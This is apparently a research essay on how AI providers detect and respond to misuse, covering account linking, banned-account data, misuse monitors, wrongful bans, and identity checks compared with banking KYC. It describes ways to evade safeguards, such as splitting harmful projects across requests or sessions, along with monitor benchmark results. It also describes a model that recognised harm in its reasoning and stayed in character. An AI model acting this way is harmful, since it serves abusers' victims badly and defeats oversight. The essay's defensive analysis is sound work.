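With forty unrelated customers, many would be busy at some times and hardly any at others. Khilar measures this variation by dividing the variance in the total number of active requests by the sum of each key's variance. The ratio is about 1 for unrelated customers and lower for keys that take turns. SynchroTrap looks for accounts that act together, whereas this method can find accounts that avoid doing so.

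Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the timing method did well at ranking the rest within 20 minutes for several kinds of software. In most tests, a random campaign account had at least a 92% chance of ranking above a random account from outside the campaign. Researchers call this probability the AUC, and random guessing would give 50%.

The tests involved at most about 3,000 accounts. If a campaign account outranks 98% of honest accounts, only about 60 honest accounts rank above it in a group that size, but 20,000 would in a population of a million. Providers would therefore need to narrow the search first or combine the ranking with payment and network evidence. Searching for campaigns without any known accounts to start from failed on real traffic.

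Khilar also found that one way of dividing work among keys left nothing for the timing method to detect, though it could cut the operator's throughput by about 40% when usage limits were tight. More importantly, timing can show that accounts use the same software but not what it is for, so a legitimate company that shares work among several keys looks exactly like a campaign.

AI companies say they use similar signals, but they haven't published their methods. Khilar quotes Anthropic's description of one campaign in which accounts had "identical patterns, shared payment methods, and coordinated timing".

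Even when a provider correctly links a group of accounts, some of them may not be abusive. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for attack drones, but the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Investigators compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques.

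Most of the accounts (560, or 67.3%) used Claude to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 used it to move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

The study also found that some obvious warning signs work badly. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, a small difference that Anthropic attributes to AI doing the technical work. Whether they used the API, a chat window or a coding tool also made little difference. A state-sponsored spying operation that Anthropic stopped in 2025 used 30 techniques, about as many as some medium-risk attackers, but received the highest possible risk score because Claude carried out most of the attack by itself.

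Anthropic found that the most dangerous attackers differed from the rest by building software that let the model link several stages of an attack with little human help. A provider can see this only across a series of requests.

All 832 accounts belonged to people Anthropic had caught, and Anthropic included only accounts with enough detail to analyse. If Anthropic detects malware more easily than other kinds of attack, malware writers will be overrepresented. The two-thirds figure may therefore not hold for cybercriminals in general. The rise in risk could mean that attackers became more dangerous, that Anthropic got better at catching dangerous ones, or both.

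The study also doesn't compare these accounts with honest ones. Security professionals write malware to test their clients' defences, and some may use as many techniques as the attackers did. Without knowing how many professionals do, a provider can't calculate how often a rule based on this study would flag the wrong person. The provider could find out by applying the rule to a random sample of all accounts and investigating those flagged.

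### When the content looks innocent

Some abusive conversations contain no sign of abuse, and most conversations in the dating-app network looked like ordinary role play. But in a few that Anthropic sampled, including some where users mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway. Monitoring that reasoning might have exposed the network sooner, though few conversations contained such a clue. The studio also used Claude to build the apps, so its programming sessions may have revealed more than the conversations with victims.

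Intent is even harder to judge in biology. One scientist used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and software that could improve them. The stated aim was to develop painkillers and antidepressants, but the collection also included starting points for substances that cause paralysis. Another scientist redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. That instruction looks suspicious, but it could also have been meant to protect an unpublished discovery.

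Anthropic's biology classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers' accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries. It could do this without deciding whether the research was dangerous, but the location rule wouldn't apply to a similar researcher in a supported country.

Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. So even when a provider has reason to worry about an institution, most of the researchers there may be doing harmless work.

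A reseller account's history is less useful because it combines the work of several people. The reseller account behind the orthopoxvirus grant application exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Someone reading them as one person's work would have seen a strange mix of interests, but the account's connections linked it to a banned account farm.

### Work split across requests

People can also hide a harmful project by dividing it into requests that look harmless. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write missile guidance software spread its work over many sessions so that no single one revealed the whole project. Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic says its safeguards performed less consistently when he broke the work into smaller pieces.

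A provider can sometimes recognize abuse from other requests on the same account. A Russian buyer of military goods asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which are all normal office work. But he also had it write briefings for his director that described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) measured how much splitting up requests helps someone get a harmful project past a model. It tested nine models on two projects and counted a run as successful if it produced at least half of what the project needed. The success rate averaged 18.7% for asking for everything at once, 26% for spreading the requests over one conversation, and 37.4% for using separate conversations. Some models resisted all three approaches about equally well.

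A provider can respond by keeping a record of each user's requests. The simplest method is to check the most recent requests together, but a user can push harmful requests out of that check by sending innocent ones. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old, and asked an AI model to judge them together. This raised the AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) from 0.71 to 0.86 with a larger model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a specially trained smaller one. Adding many innocent requests still caused far more false alarms.

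Magnet, the detector that Isak and Dressman propose, keeps a checklist for each user. Experts list the parts that a harmful project requires. For a fake login site, these might include a page that collects passwords and a program that sends emails. After each session, Magnet ticks off anything the user has obtained, and it flags the user once enough items on one project's list are ticked. Innocent sessions don't remove ticks, so an abuser can't dilute the evidence with them.

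But honest users can't remove ticks either. A web developer may build login pages one month and email software the next, and she will collect more ticks the longer she stays a customer. Like a detector that judges every request separately, Magnet could therefore be most likely to flag the longest-standing customers. Letting old ticks expire would help these customers, but it would also help an abuser who spreads requests out over time.

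A reseller creates problems for both methods. Its account might complete a checklist with harmless pieces from a dozen people. Someone who spreads a project over several accounts might never complete one. Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses one account, so a provider would need to link accounts before it could rely on Magnet.

Monitors also have to raise the alarm at a useful time. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated conversations between users and AI agents. They gave credit for timing only if the first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful and no later than the step that achieved the user's goal. These are the results for harmful projects split into smaller requests, with the monitors allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations:

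| What the monitor judged | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, with the whole conversation as context | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages picked out by another model | 93% | 50% |

Access to the whole conversation clearly helped, but most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. An early flag could still be useful if it only alerts an investigator, but it is more of a problem if it automatically stops the work.

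On most models, the action-based monitors also flagged 28–48% of conversations in which the agent refused as soon as the request turned harmful. A provider might want to know about those users, but it shouldn't count them as people who received dangerous help.

A 10% false positive rate would also be far too high for automatic bans. With 1,000 abusers among a million users, the monitor that read whole conversations would flag about 956 of the abusers and 99,900 honest people. The simulated conversations came from one AI model, so real abusers might be harder to catch.

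### What providers keep and share

A monitor can compare sessions only if the provider has kept records of them. OpenAI's standard 30-day logs would be little help against someone who spread a project over three months. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no content.

Companies that handle medical records or trade secrets have good reasons to want zero data retention, but abusers want it too. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, users of a platform for virologists in unsupported countries could still reach Claude through companies that offer zero data retention.

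Automatic checks can still block a request as it arrives, and the platform's developers said the virologists were sensitive to these blocks. But an investigator who becomes suspicious later can't read what the customer asked. Anthropic concluded that offering advanced biology safely requires retaining some data, as well as evidence about the customer and institution.

A provider may be able to detect abuse while keeping little or no customer text. Khilar's timing method needs only the API key and the times of each request and answer. Magnet needs a checklist, which a provider could update during a session before deleting the text. Customers might still object to the checklist, because a list of what someone has obtained can be sensitive too. A provider could also allow zero retention for most work and require records only for the few subjects where detecting abuse late could be disastrous.

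Companies that share evidence can find abuse that none of them could see alone. After finding the dating-app network, Anthropic alerted the other companies whose models the studio used and sent details about the apps to Apple and Google. It also published some of the studio's web addresses and a proxy's IP address so that any other provider could search its own records for them.

Anthropic says it shares this information after an investigation, which can take weeks. Email blocklists are much faster and often add an infected computer within hours. AI companies could similarly exchange the addresses of known proxies or coded versions of card numbers without sharing anyone's conversations.

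Faster sharing would also spread mistakes faster. If several companies automatically banned everyone on a common list, an innocent customer could lose access to all of them at once and have to appeal to each one. Treating a listing as a reason to investigate would be safer.

### Wrongful bans

In March 2026, Meta told Camille Hanson that it would delete her Facebook and Instagram accounts for fraud and deception. She and her husband used the accounts to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't appeal again. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) recounts the case from a *New York Times* investigation.

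Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, had her accounts hacked and then lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta's employees, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper intervened. The owner of a stolen API key could face the same kind of accusation.

Meta said in March that it would rely more on AI to decide which accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review. Meta told reporters that older tools had banned the five accounts they asked about. It also said its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations.

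That may be true, but Constantin gives no figure for how many mistakes the staff made. If their error rate was high, a 13% improvement would still leave many people wrongly banned. The new tools could also make more mistakes in total if Meta uses them to judge more accounts. Using AI for appeals is also risky, because a similar system may repeat the original mistake.

Anthropic's figures suggest that wrongful bans have become more common there too. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* lists 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for the second half of 2025. Comparing these with its figures for the first half of 2026 gives:

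| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals per 1,000 bans | 36 | 35 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3% | 11% |
| Reversals per 1,000 bans | 1.2 | 3.7 |

Banned users appealed at about the same rate in both periods, but their appeals succeeded three times as often in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period. The count of reversals excludes wrongly banned customers who never appealed.

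If a provider mistakenly bans a company whose app depends on its model, the app may stop working for thousands of people who have done nothing wrong. The company can reduce this risk by keeping an account with a second provider, but some abusers do this too.

Providers can make mistakes less harmful by starting with a milder response than a ban. When SynchroTrap found groups of suspicious accounts, Facebook asked their users to solve CAPTCHAs and cancelled the suspicious activity. This gave people whose accounts had been hijacked a chance to keep them, but SynchroTrap caught 5–15% of the accounts again, partly because some attackers solved the CAPTCHAs.

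An AI company could suspend one API key or lower an account's rate limit while it investigates. Anthropic already asks some suspicious customers for identification before it bans them. These measures give a real abuser more time, so they are a poor choice when a few more answers from the model could cause serious harm.

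## Do identity checks keep bad customers out?

Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to come back, but they are a poor way to tell good customers from bad ones. When researchers emailed thousands of firms to ask for an anonymous company, the replies hardly depended on whether the customer looked harmless or dangerous. AI companies have a better chance of keeping bad customers out if they check only the few people who want a dangerous capability, because they can refuse anyone who doesn't show a good reason to need it.

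### How a bank checks a customer

Banks follow know-your-customer (KYC) rules to prevent money laundering, which means disguising where criminal money came from. When a food importer applies for an account at an American bank, the bank asks for the company's legal name, address and registration number, then checks the answers against official documents and databases.

Next, the bank looks for the people who really own the company. The importer may belong to a second company, which belongs to a third. American rules generally require the bank to identify everyone who owns at least a quarter of the business, and one person who controls it. The bank also has to judge how risky the customer is and ask riskier customers more questions. Regulators call this the risk-based approach.

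Once the account is open, the bank monitors it. If the importer starts receiving large round sums from a jewellery dealer, staff look for an explanation. If they can't find one, they send the government a suspicious activity report without telling the customer.

According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024), American firms filed 3.6 million suspicious activity reports in 2022, up from just over 60,000 in 1996. The rise could mean that firms detect more crime, or that they report anything doubtful to protect themselves.

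### Asking 3,771 firms for an anonymous company

A shell company does no real business, but it can own property and hold a bank account. If nobody knows who owns it, criminals can use it to move money without being identified. International standards therefore require the firms that set up companies to identify their customers.

*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) tested whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identities. The researchers sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 firms in 181 countries, posing as consultants who wanted to set up a confidential company. Some of the consultants came from small, rich countries with little corruption. Others came from corruption-prone countries and worked in government procurement, or came from countries associated with terrorism and said they worked for Islamic charities in Saudi Arabia. The researchers assigned the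 emails to firms at random, so any consistent difference in the replies came from the emails, not the firms.

A firm that followed the standards would ask for a certified copy of a photo ID. The team repeated the experiment a decade later, and Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the results:

| Firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
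| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Asked for certified ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for uncertified ID | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Offered a company without ID | 8.7% | 10% |

In the first round, 22% of the firms that replied asked for no identification. A customer had to approach about 11 firms, on average, to get such an offer. The figure was more than 25 in tax havens and only about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD. American firms rarely answered, but they offered an untraceable company in 274 of their 660 replies.

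The customer's apparent risk made little difference. Emails that hinted at corruption got fewer replies, but also fewer requests for proper identification. Findley and colleagues suspect that careful firms stopped answering while careless ones did not. The terrorism profile deterred firms more, reducing both replies and offers of untraceable companies.

Telling firms about the international standards had no significant effect on whether they complied. Telling them that the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax authority, enforced the standards did reduce offers without ID, even though the claim was false (Sharman, 2014). Firms apparently worry more about an agency that might fine them than about a rule.

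The experiment may overstate the problem, because nobody completed a purchase and some firms might have asked for a passport later. Some of the firms that didn't reply may have been screening out customers they distrusted, though refusals hardly varied with risk. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the small decline may not be real. But governments tightened the rules in the decade between the rounds, and the results show no sign of improvement.

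One reason may be that governments often collect owners' names without checking them. Findley and colleagues found an entry in the British company register for a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven". They also found that countries' written rules in 2010 explained about 17% of the variation in what firms did in the first round.

### Do banks do better?

Banks face closer supervision than the firms that sell shell companies, so we might expect them to be more careful. For *Banking bad?* (2024), Findley, Nielson and Sharman formed real shell companies and asked banks around the world to open accounts for them. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports that the experiment involved 12 companies, 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries that help customers get accounts. The companies came from places as different as New Zealand,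 the Seychelles and Pakistan.

The banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies. Findley and colleagues think bank staff follow the same routine for every customer. Greed doesn't explain the result, because the banks were no keener on a company that claimed $30 million in annual revenue than on one that claimed $500,000.

Banks were more likely to refuse or not reply when there were signs of terrorist financing. But banks that noticed a risk tended to reject the customer, even though the risk-based approach calls for asking more questions. About a third of the replies that asked for further documents didn't say the documents had to identify the company's real owner, so papers for any representative might have been enough.

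An AI company could easily develop the same habit, because checking that a passport is genuine is a much more routine task than judging whether its owner should have help with virology.

### How much criminal money do the rules catch?

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimates that the whole anti-money-laundering system affects less than 0.1% of criminal finances. According to the underlying figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds a year, while businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar intercepted. Pol admits that the data are poor and the findings can't be definitive. Judge and Kashyap cite higher estimates of 0.2% from the United Nations and 1.1% from Europol, but even at those rates criminals keep about 99% of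 their money.

The best reply is that seizures are the wrong measure because, as Judge and Kashyap point out, there would be nothing to seize if the rules deterred every criminal. They look instead at whether the records help investigators. In a survey of staff at six American law enforcement agencies, 72% had used reports from banks and other firms in existing investigations. More than 83% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division recommended for prosecution had a main suspect who appeared in a related report.

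The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Banks also have to report cash transactions above $10,000, a threshold Congress has not raised since 1970, so many people who handle a lot of money appear in the reports anyway. The survey is better evidence because it records what investigators said they had used.

Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that anti-money laundering (AML) rules act as a tax on crime. It relies on Dutch police records of six operations that smuggled drug money to Colombia, typically in packages of €300,000. The smugglers had to exchange small notes for large ones, pay couriers and buy plane tickets. This cost 10–15% of the money smuggled, or up to €45,000 per package, compared with about €1,500 for a bank transfer.

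This shows that the rules can make laundering expensive, though the six cases cover only criminals who chose cash, and others may have used banks without trouble. A $5 fake account, by contrast, adds only 1% to an AI abuser's costs if the provider bans it after $500 of usage. An identity check would have to raise the price of that account to $50–75 to cost the abuser proportionally as much as the Dutch smugglers paid.

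Officials disagree about what the banking rules are for. Ferwerda (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy*, heard answers ranging from fighting drug crime to complying with international recommendations. An AI company could also have several aims, such as enforcing regional bans, stopping banned users from returning, or keeping weapons knowledge from dangerous people. A passport check could work well for one of these aims and fail for another.

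### Borrowed, invented and forged identities

In 2009, Thai forces seized a plane carrying 35 tons of North Korean weapons bound for Iran. The company that hired the plane had one director, Lu Zhang, a 28-year-old who worked at a Burger King in Auckland. A company-formation firm paid her $15 for each document she signed, and she was the director of scores of companies. Findley, Nielson and Sharman report that she knew nothing about the weapons and that investigators never identified the people behind the deal.

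Criminals use bank customers in a similar way. A money mule is someone who lets criminals move money through his account, sometimes for a fee and sometimes without understanding what is happening. The mule has a real passport and a matching face, so the bank correctly confirms his identity, but the criminal still gets to use the account.

AI resellers could recruit people too. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three AI labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts in distillation campaigns. At Lu Zhang's price of $15 each, verified identities for all of those accounts would cost $360,000, which the labs could easily pay. Finding 24,000 willing people in supported countries would be harder, and any of them could talk to a journalist or the police.

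A synthetic identity doesn't belong to any real person. A criminal might combine a child's real Social Security number with an invented name and date of birth, open a small credit account, and pay the bills for a year or two. The invented person then has a credit history, which a bank will find when it checks its databases. The sellers who left fake Twitter accounts to age before selling them had the same idea. Synthetic identities are less useful against a company that asks to see a passport, because an invented person doesn't have one.

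AI has made forged documents cheaper. In 2024, the technology news outlet 404 Media paid a website $15 for a realistic picture of a fake driving licence and used one of the website's images to pass an identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. Later that year, the US Treasury's financial crime unit warned banks that criminals were using AI-generated documents, photos and videos to open accounts.

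Anthropic and OpenAI both reject scans and screenshots and require users to show an original, physical document on camera. This should stop people who have only bought a picture of an ID. It is less reliable against someone who can feed false video to the checking software. The Russian-speaking group that Anthropic described had automated the whole process of getting accounts past identity checks on other platforms.

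### What AI companies ask for

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced identity checks for organisations that wanted its most advanced models. Singh reported that one government ID could at first verify one organisation every 90 days. The same person could therefore verify about four a year. OpenAI now limits each person to one account or organisation and warns that further attempts may lead to blocked access (*API Organization Verification*).

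This limit may be more valuable than the check itself. Friedman and Resnick showed why people can easily escape a bad reputation when new identities are easy to get. A banned customer can't reuse his passport, so he needs another person's help to return.

OpenAI may also verify the business by asking for its legal name, address, tax or registration number, official documents, and proof that the applicant has authority to act for it. The list doesn't include the business's owners, although OpenAI says it may carry out risk screening. Finding the owner matters because a shell company can have a genuine registration number, and the Chinese lab MiniMax ran its reseller through a shell company.

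Organisations that fail the check can keep the access they already had, so it protects only particular models and features. Anthropic also checks only some users, which spares most customers the trouble, but an abuser may be able to do a lot before anyone asks for identification.

### Trusted access programmes

A trusted access programme gives vetted customers capabilities that a company withholds from the public. OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity is called Daybreak. Security workers need it because finding a software flaw takes much the same skills whether the person plans to fix it or exploit it, so a model that refuses attackers will also refuse many defenders.

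| Programme | Who can get in | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare individual exceptions | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval | A more advanced model specialised for cybersecurity |
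| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Approved customers on paid plans, the API or linked cloud accounts | One of three levels of access on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Approved life sciences researchers | Advanced biology capabilities |

OpenAI asks applicants about their security skills, the work they plan to do and the systems they will use. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Blue covers work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks, while Red also covers authorised simulated attacks. Customers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into a product for others.

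To join OpenAI's trusted cyber access programme, individuals must have a paid plan and protect their account with a physical security key, a small device they need at hand to sign in. OpenAI accepts only keys whose secret can't be copied to another device, and it removes people who stop using a suitable key. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, applicants also go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer (KYC) check.

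Anthropic expanded its cyber programme from one level of access to three on 6 October 2026, according to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic says customers who reach Claude through Microsoft's cloud must link their cloud subscription to an Anthropic account before they apply. Without this requirement, a cloud customer might avoid Anthropic's checks by buying from Microsoft.

Access to Claude Mythos 5.2 depends on vetting. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that the company offers the model to selected organisations because its cybersecurity and biology capabilities could also do harm. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* reports that an earlier expansion brought the number of groups with Mythos access to about 200. Some get access through Project Glasswing, which SecurityWeek says focuses on organisations that protect critical infrastructure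 and meet strict security requirements.

### Why it is easier to check a few customers

A company can examine a small group of applicants properly. If each application takes half an hour, a team of ten could review 10,000 in about three months, but a million would take them about 25 years. The company would have to automate almost all of the review, and would probably end up with the sort of routine that Findley and colleagues found at banks.

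Requiring customers to apply for access also shifts the burden of proof to them. A provider needs evidence of wrongdoing to ban an ordinary customer, but it can refuse an application for a specialised cyber model if it isn't convinced that the applicant should have it. Likewise, it can turn away a virologist whose application is unconvincing without proving that he wants to build a weapon, and he can still use an ordinary model for his other work.

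Applicants to these programmes usually have employers, published work or clients, which are hard to invent quickly. They also have more to lose than a reseller who has thousands of throwaway accounts and expects to lose some every day. A security firm that resold its access, for example, would risk its contracts.

Vetting still can't rule out misuse by someone with excellent credentials. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and the company combines them with other safeguards. The programmes also protect a capability only until rejected applicants can get the same help from an open-weight model or a less careful company.

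### When somebody else uses the account

An identity check at sign-up shows who opened an account, but someone else may be sending the requests a month later. Anthropic could verify a reseller's passport and still know nothing about the hundreds of people who buy from him. A thief with a stolen API key benefits from the victim's reputation without showing any identification. Strict checks could even make key theft worse, because a verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one.

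Physical security keys only partly help with this. They protect website sign-ins, but a person can't touch a device for each of the thousands of requests that software sends a day. The software instead uses an API key, which a thief can copy.

OpenAI therefore also requires customers using GPT-6 Cyber through the API to send requests from an approved internet address, so a stolen key doesn't work from anywhere else. A thief can't get around this by renting a home internet connection from a proxy network, because the request must come from the victim's own address. A thief who has broken into the victim's computers may still be able to send requests from there.

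Organisations also have to switch Daybreak on for particular projects, and keys from other projects don't carry the extra permissions. A company that builds a public chatbot and also employs security testers can put them in separate projects, so a leaked chatbot key doesn't expose the dangerous capability.

For ordinary accounts, repeated checks would be more useful than a single strict one. A mule who sold his identity for $15 may not answer when the provider asks for a new selfie three months later. The reseller would have to stay in touch with thousands of people and keep paying them. Honest customers would have to take the selfies too, so it makes sense to ask mainly when an account's usage or internet connection changes, as banks do with unusual payments.

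### From banking to AI law

Some AI governance researchers have treated banking as a model. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to apply KYC checks to customers who use enough of it to train advanced AI. Banking's record doesn't show that such checks would identify people with bad intentions. But the proposal concerned a few very large customers, who would be easier to examine than everyone with a bank account. The checks would also at least give the government a record of who those customers were.

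The US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. Companies would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A company with a good enough programme for preventing abuse could have asked for an exemption from the identity checks.

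The proposal depended on two presidential orders. In 2021, Donald Trump signed the order behind the identity checks. In 2023, Joe Biden signed the order behind the reports on AI training, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. The proposal was aimed at customers who rent computers to run their own software, so it probably would not have covered someone who only sends questions to Claude or GPT through an API.

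American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a data centre abroad. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control that kind of remote use. The House of Representatives passed one version of the bill in September 2024 and another in January 2026, but it also needs the Senate's approval. Cloud companies would need to know who their customers are to obey the controls, though the bill wouldn't order them to check passports.

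In 2026 the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and lifted them at the end of June after several weeks of talks. MeriTalk reports that Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. The restrictions gave Anthropic a strong reason to control who uses its models, but they applied only to that company and did not create a general duty to identify customers.

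AI companies have therefore designed most of their own identity checks. They can change the rules quickly, as OpenAI did with its 90-day limit. But an AI company that skips these checks may gain customers from stricter competitors, whereas a bank can be fined for skipping its own.

### Who gets shut out?

In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had banned them immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa. Anthropic offers Claude in New Zealand and had charged him for a subscription two days before banning him. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems.

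Anthropic's published policy restricts access by country, not nationality. Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its article, so the reason for the bans is unclear. Some of these users may have opened their accounts in Russia, which Anthropic's rules make grounds for a ban. One published a letter in which the company mentioned "a large number of signals" without specifying them. Some people with Chinese passports passed the check, so Anthropic doesn't seem to reject everyone from an unsupported country.

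These reports come from people who were angry enough to post online, and they don't show how many Russians passed without trouble. But if Anthropic did use passports to decide where people live, it made a serious mistake. A passport shows citizenship, and many Russians left the country because they opposed its government. A visa or a local bill would be better evidence of where somebody lives.

Banks have a long history of similar exclusions, known as de-risking. When a bank thinks a group of customers might bring fines, it may close all their accounts instead of examining each one. Charities that work in war zones, small money-transfer firms and refugees often suffer as a result. Staff who don't want to investigate customers can shut them all out this way, instead of letting them all in as in the bank experiment.

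Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between stopping money laundering, protecting civil liberties and letting people use financial services. They think banks and governments could still improve all three before having to sacrifice one for another. An AI company could do the same by accepting more kinds of evidence and explaining its decisions.

Checks can also fail for technical reasons. OpenAI removed some people from Daybreak Blue after finding an error in its verification process. It apologised but told them to reapply, with no guarantee of success. In a forum post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a self-described security researcher wrote that Anthropic's programme had accepted him instantly while OpenAI's kept rejecting him. OpenAI says its support staff can't override a verification decision, so an honest applicant who is rejected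 may have no one to appeal to.

Identity checks also put the documents themselves at risk. Anthropic uses a company called Persona to collect and hold ID pictures and selfies. Anthropic doesn't copy them to its own systems but can view them through Persona when needed, for example to decide an appeal. It says it doesn't use them to train its models and that Persona must delete them within set limits.

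This arrangement keeps the pictures away from Anthropic's other data, but it also means that one supplier holds documents for many companies' customers. In 2025, the chat service Discord said attackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a company that handled its customer support. People can't change their faces after a leak the way they can change a password. Governments lose sensitive records too. Judge and Kashyap recount how reporters obtained more than 2,500 documents from the US Treasury's financial crime unit in 2020, most of them suspicious activity reports.

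### Proving eligibility without giving a name

A provider can stop banned users from returning without knowing their names, as long as it can tell whether it has seen the same person before. In 2024, researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations proposed "personhood credentials" that would show only this.

A trusted issuer, such as a government office, would check a person's documents once and put a digital credential on his phone. When he opened an account with an AI company, the phone would use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company would learn that he held a valid credential, but not which one.

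The phone would also combine a secret number with the company's name to produce a code. A person would always get the same code at Anthropic, so a banned user couldn't return as someone new. He would get a different code at OpenAI, so the two companies couldn't combine their records of him. The issuer wouldn't learn where he had used the credential. This would serve the same purpose as Ford and Strauss's pseudonym parties, without requiring everyone to turn up in person.

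A similar credential could prove that someone is over 18, lives in a supported country or works at a recognised laboratory. The Russian in New Zealand could show that he lived there without revealing his nationality.

Credentials wouldn't stop people from selling their identities, and a mule would be even safer because the company wouldn't know his name. A mistaken ban would also be more serious. Today, a wrongly banned customer can often open another account, but this system would shut him out for good unless the company had a fair appeals process. People without official documents might not get a credential at all.

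Anonymity would also remove the threat of arrest. Redwood Research's proposal for a separate biology service relied on reporting dangerous users to the FBI, which a company can't do if it knows them only by a code. The issuer could keep the ability to reveal names under a court order, but then everyone's privacy would depend on the issuer and the courts. It seems reasonable to ask for a real name and an employer from users of a model that can help design a virus, but someone who wants help with a spreadsheet should be able to prove they aren't a returning abuser without handing over a passport.

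## Where does the comparison with spam and fraud break down?

The comparison breaks down for rare, severe harms and for abusers who don't need the provider's model. Spam filters and banks succeed if they keep losses low, but a single weapons project could be a disaster. Someone banned from Claude can also download another model. In other ways, AI companies are better placed than email providers and banks, because they can often see an operation while the abuser is still planning it and they control what their models answer.

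### Losses that nobody can tolerate

Gmail lets through perhaps one bad message in a thousand, and criminals take about 6p of every £100 that British cardholders spend. People put up with these losses because most are small and banks refund almost all unauthorised card fraud. Much AI abuse, such as free-credit fraud, is similarly tolerable.

The comparison breaks down for weapons research, because a filter that stopped 999 out of 1,000 malicious projects could still allow a catastrophe. The bird flu researcher whom Anthropic caught in May 2026 planned to introduce mutations linked to infecting mammals and spreading through the air. Related viruses have killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but don't yet spread easily between people. The research could also help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the researcher meant any harm.

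Attacks on infrastructure could also do damage that a refund can't repair. Hackers linked to ShinyHunters broke into an energy company and claimed they could control the current from car chargers in its customers' homes.

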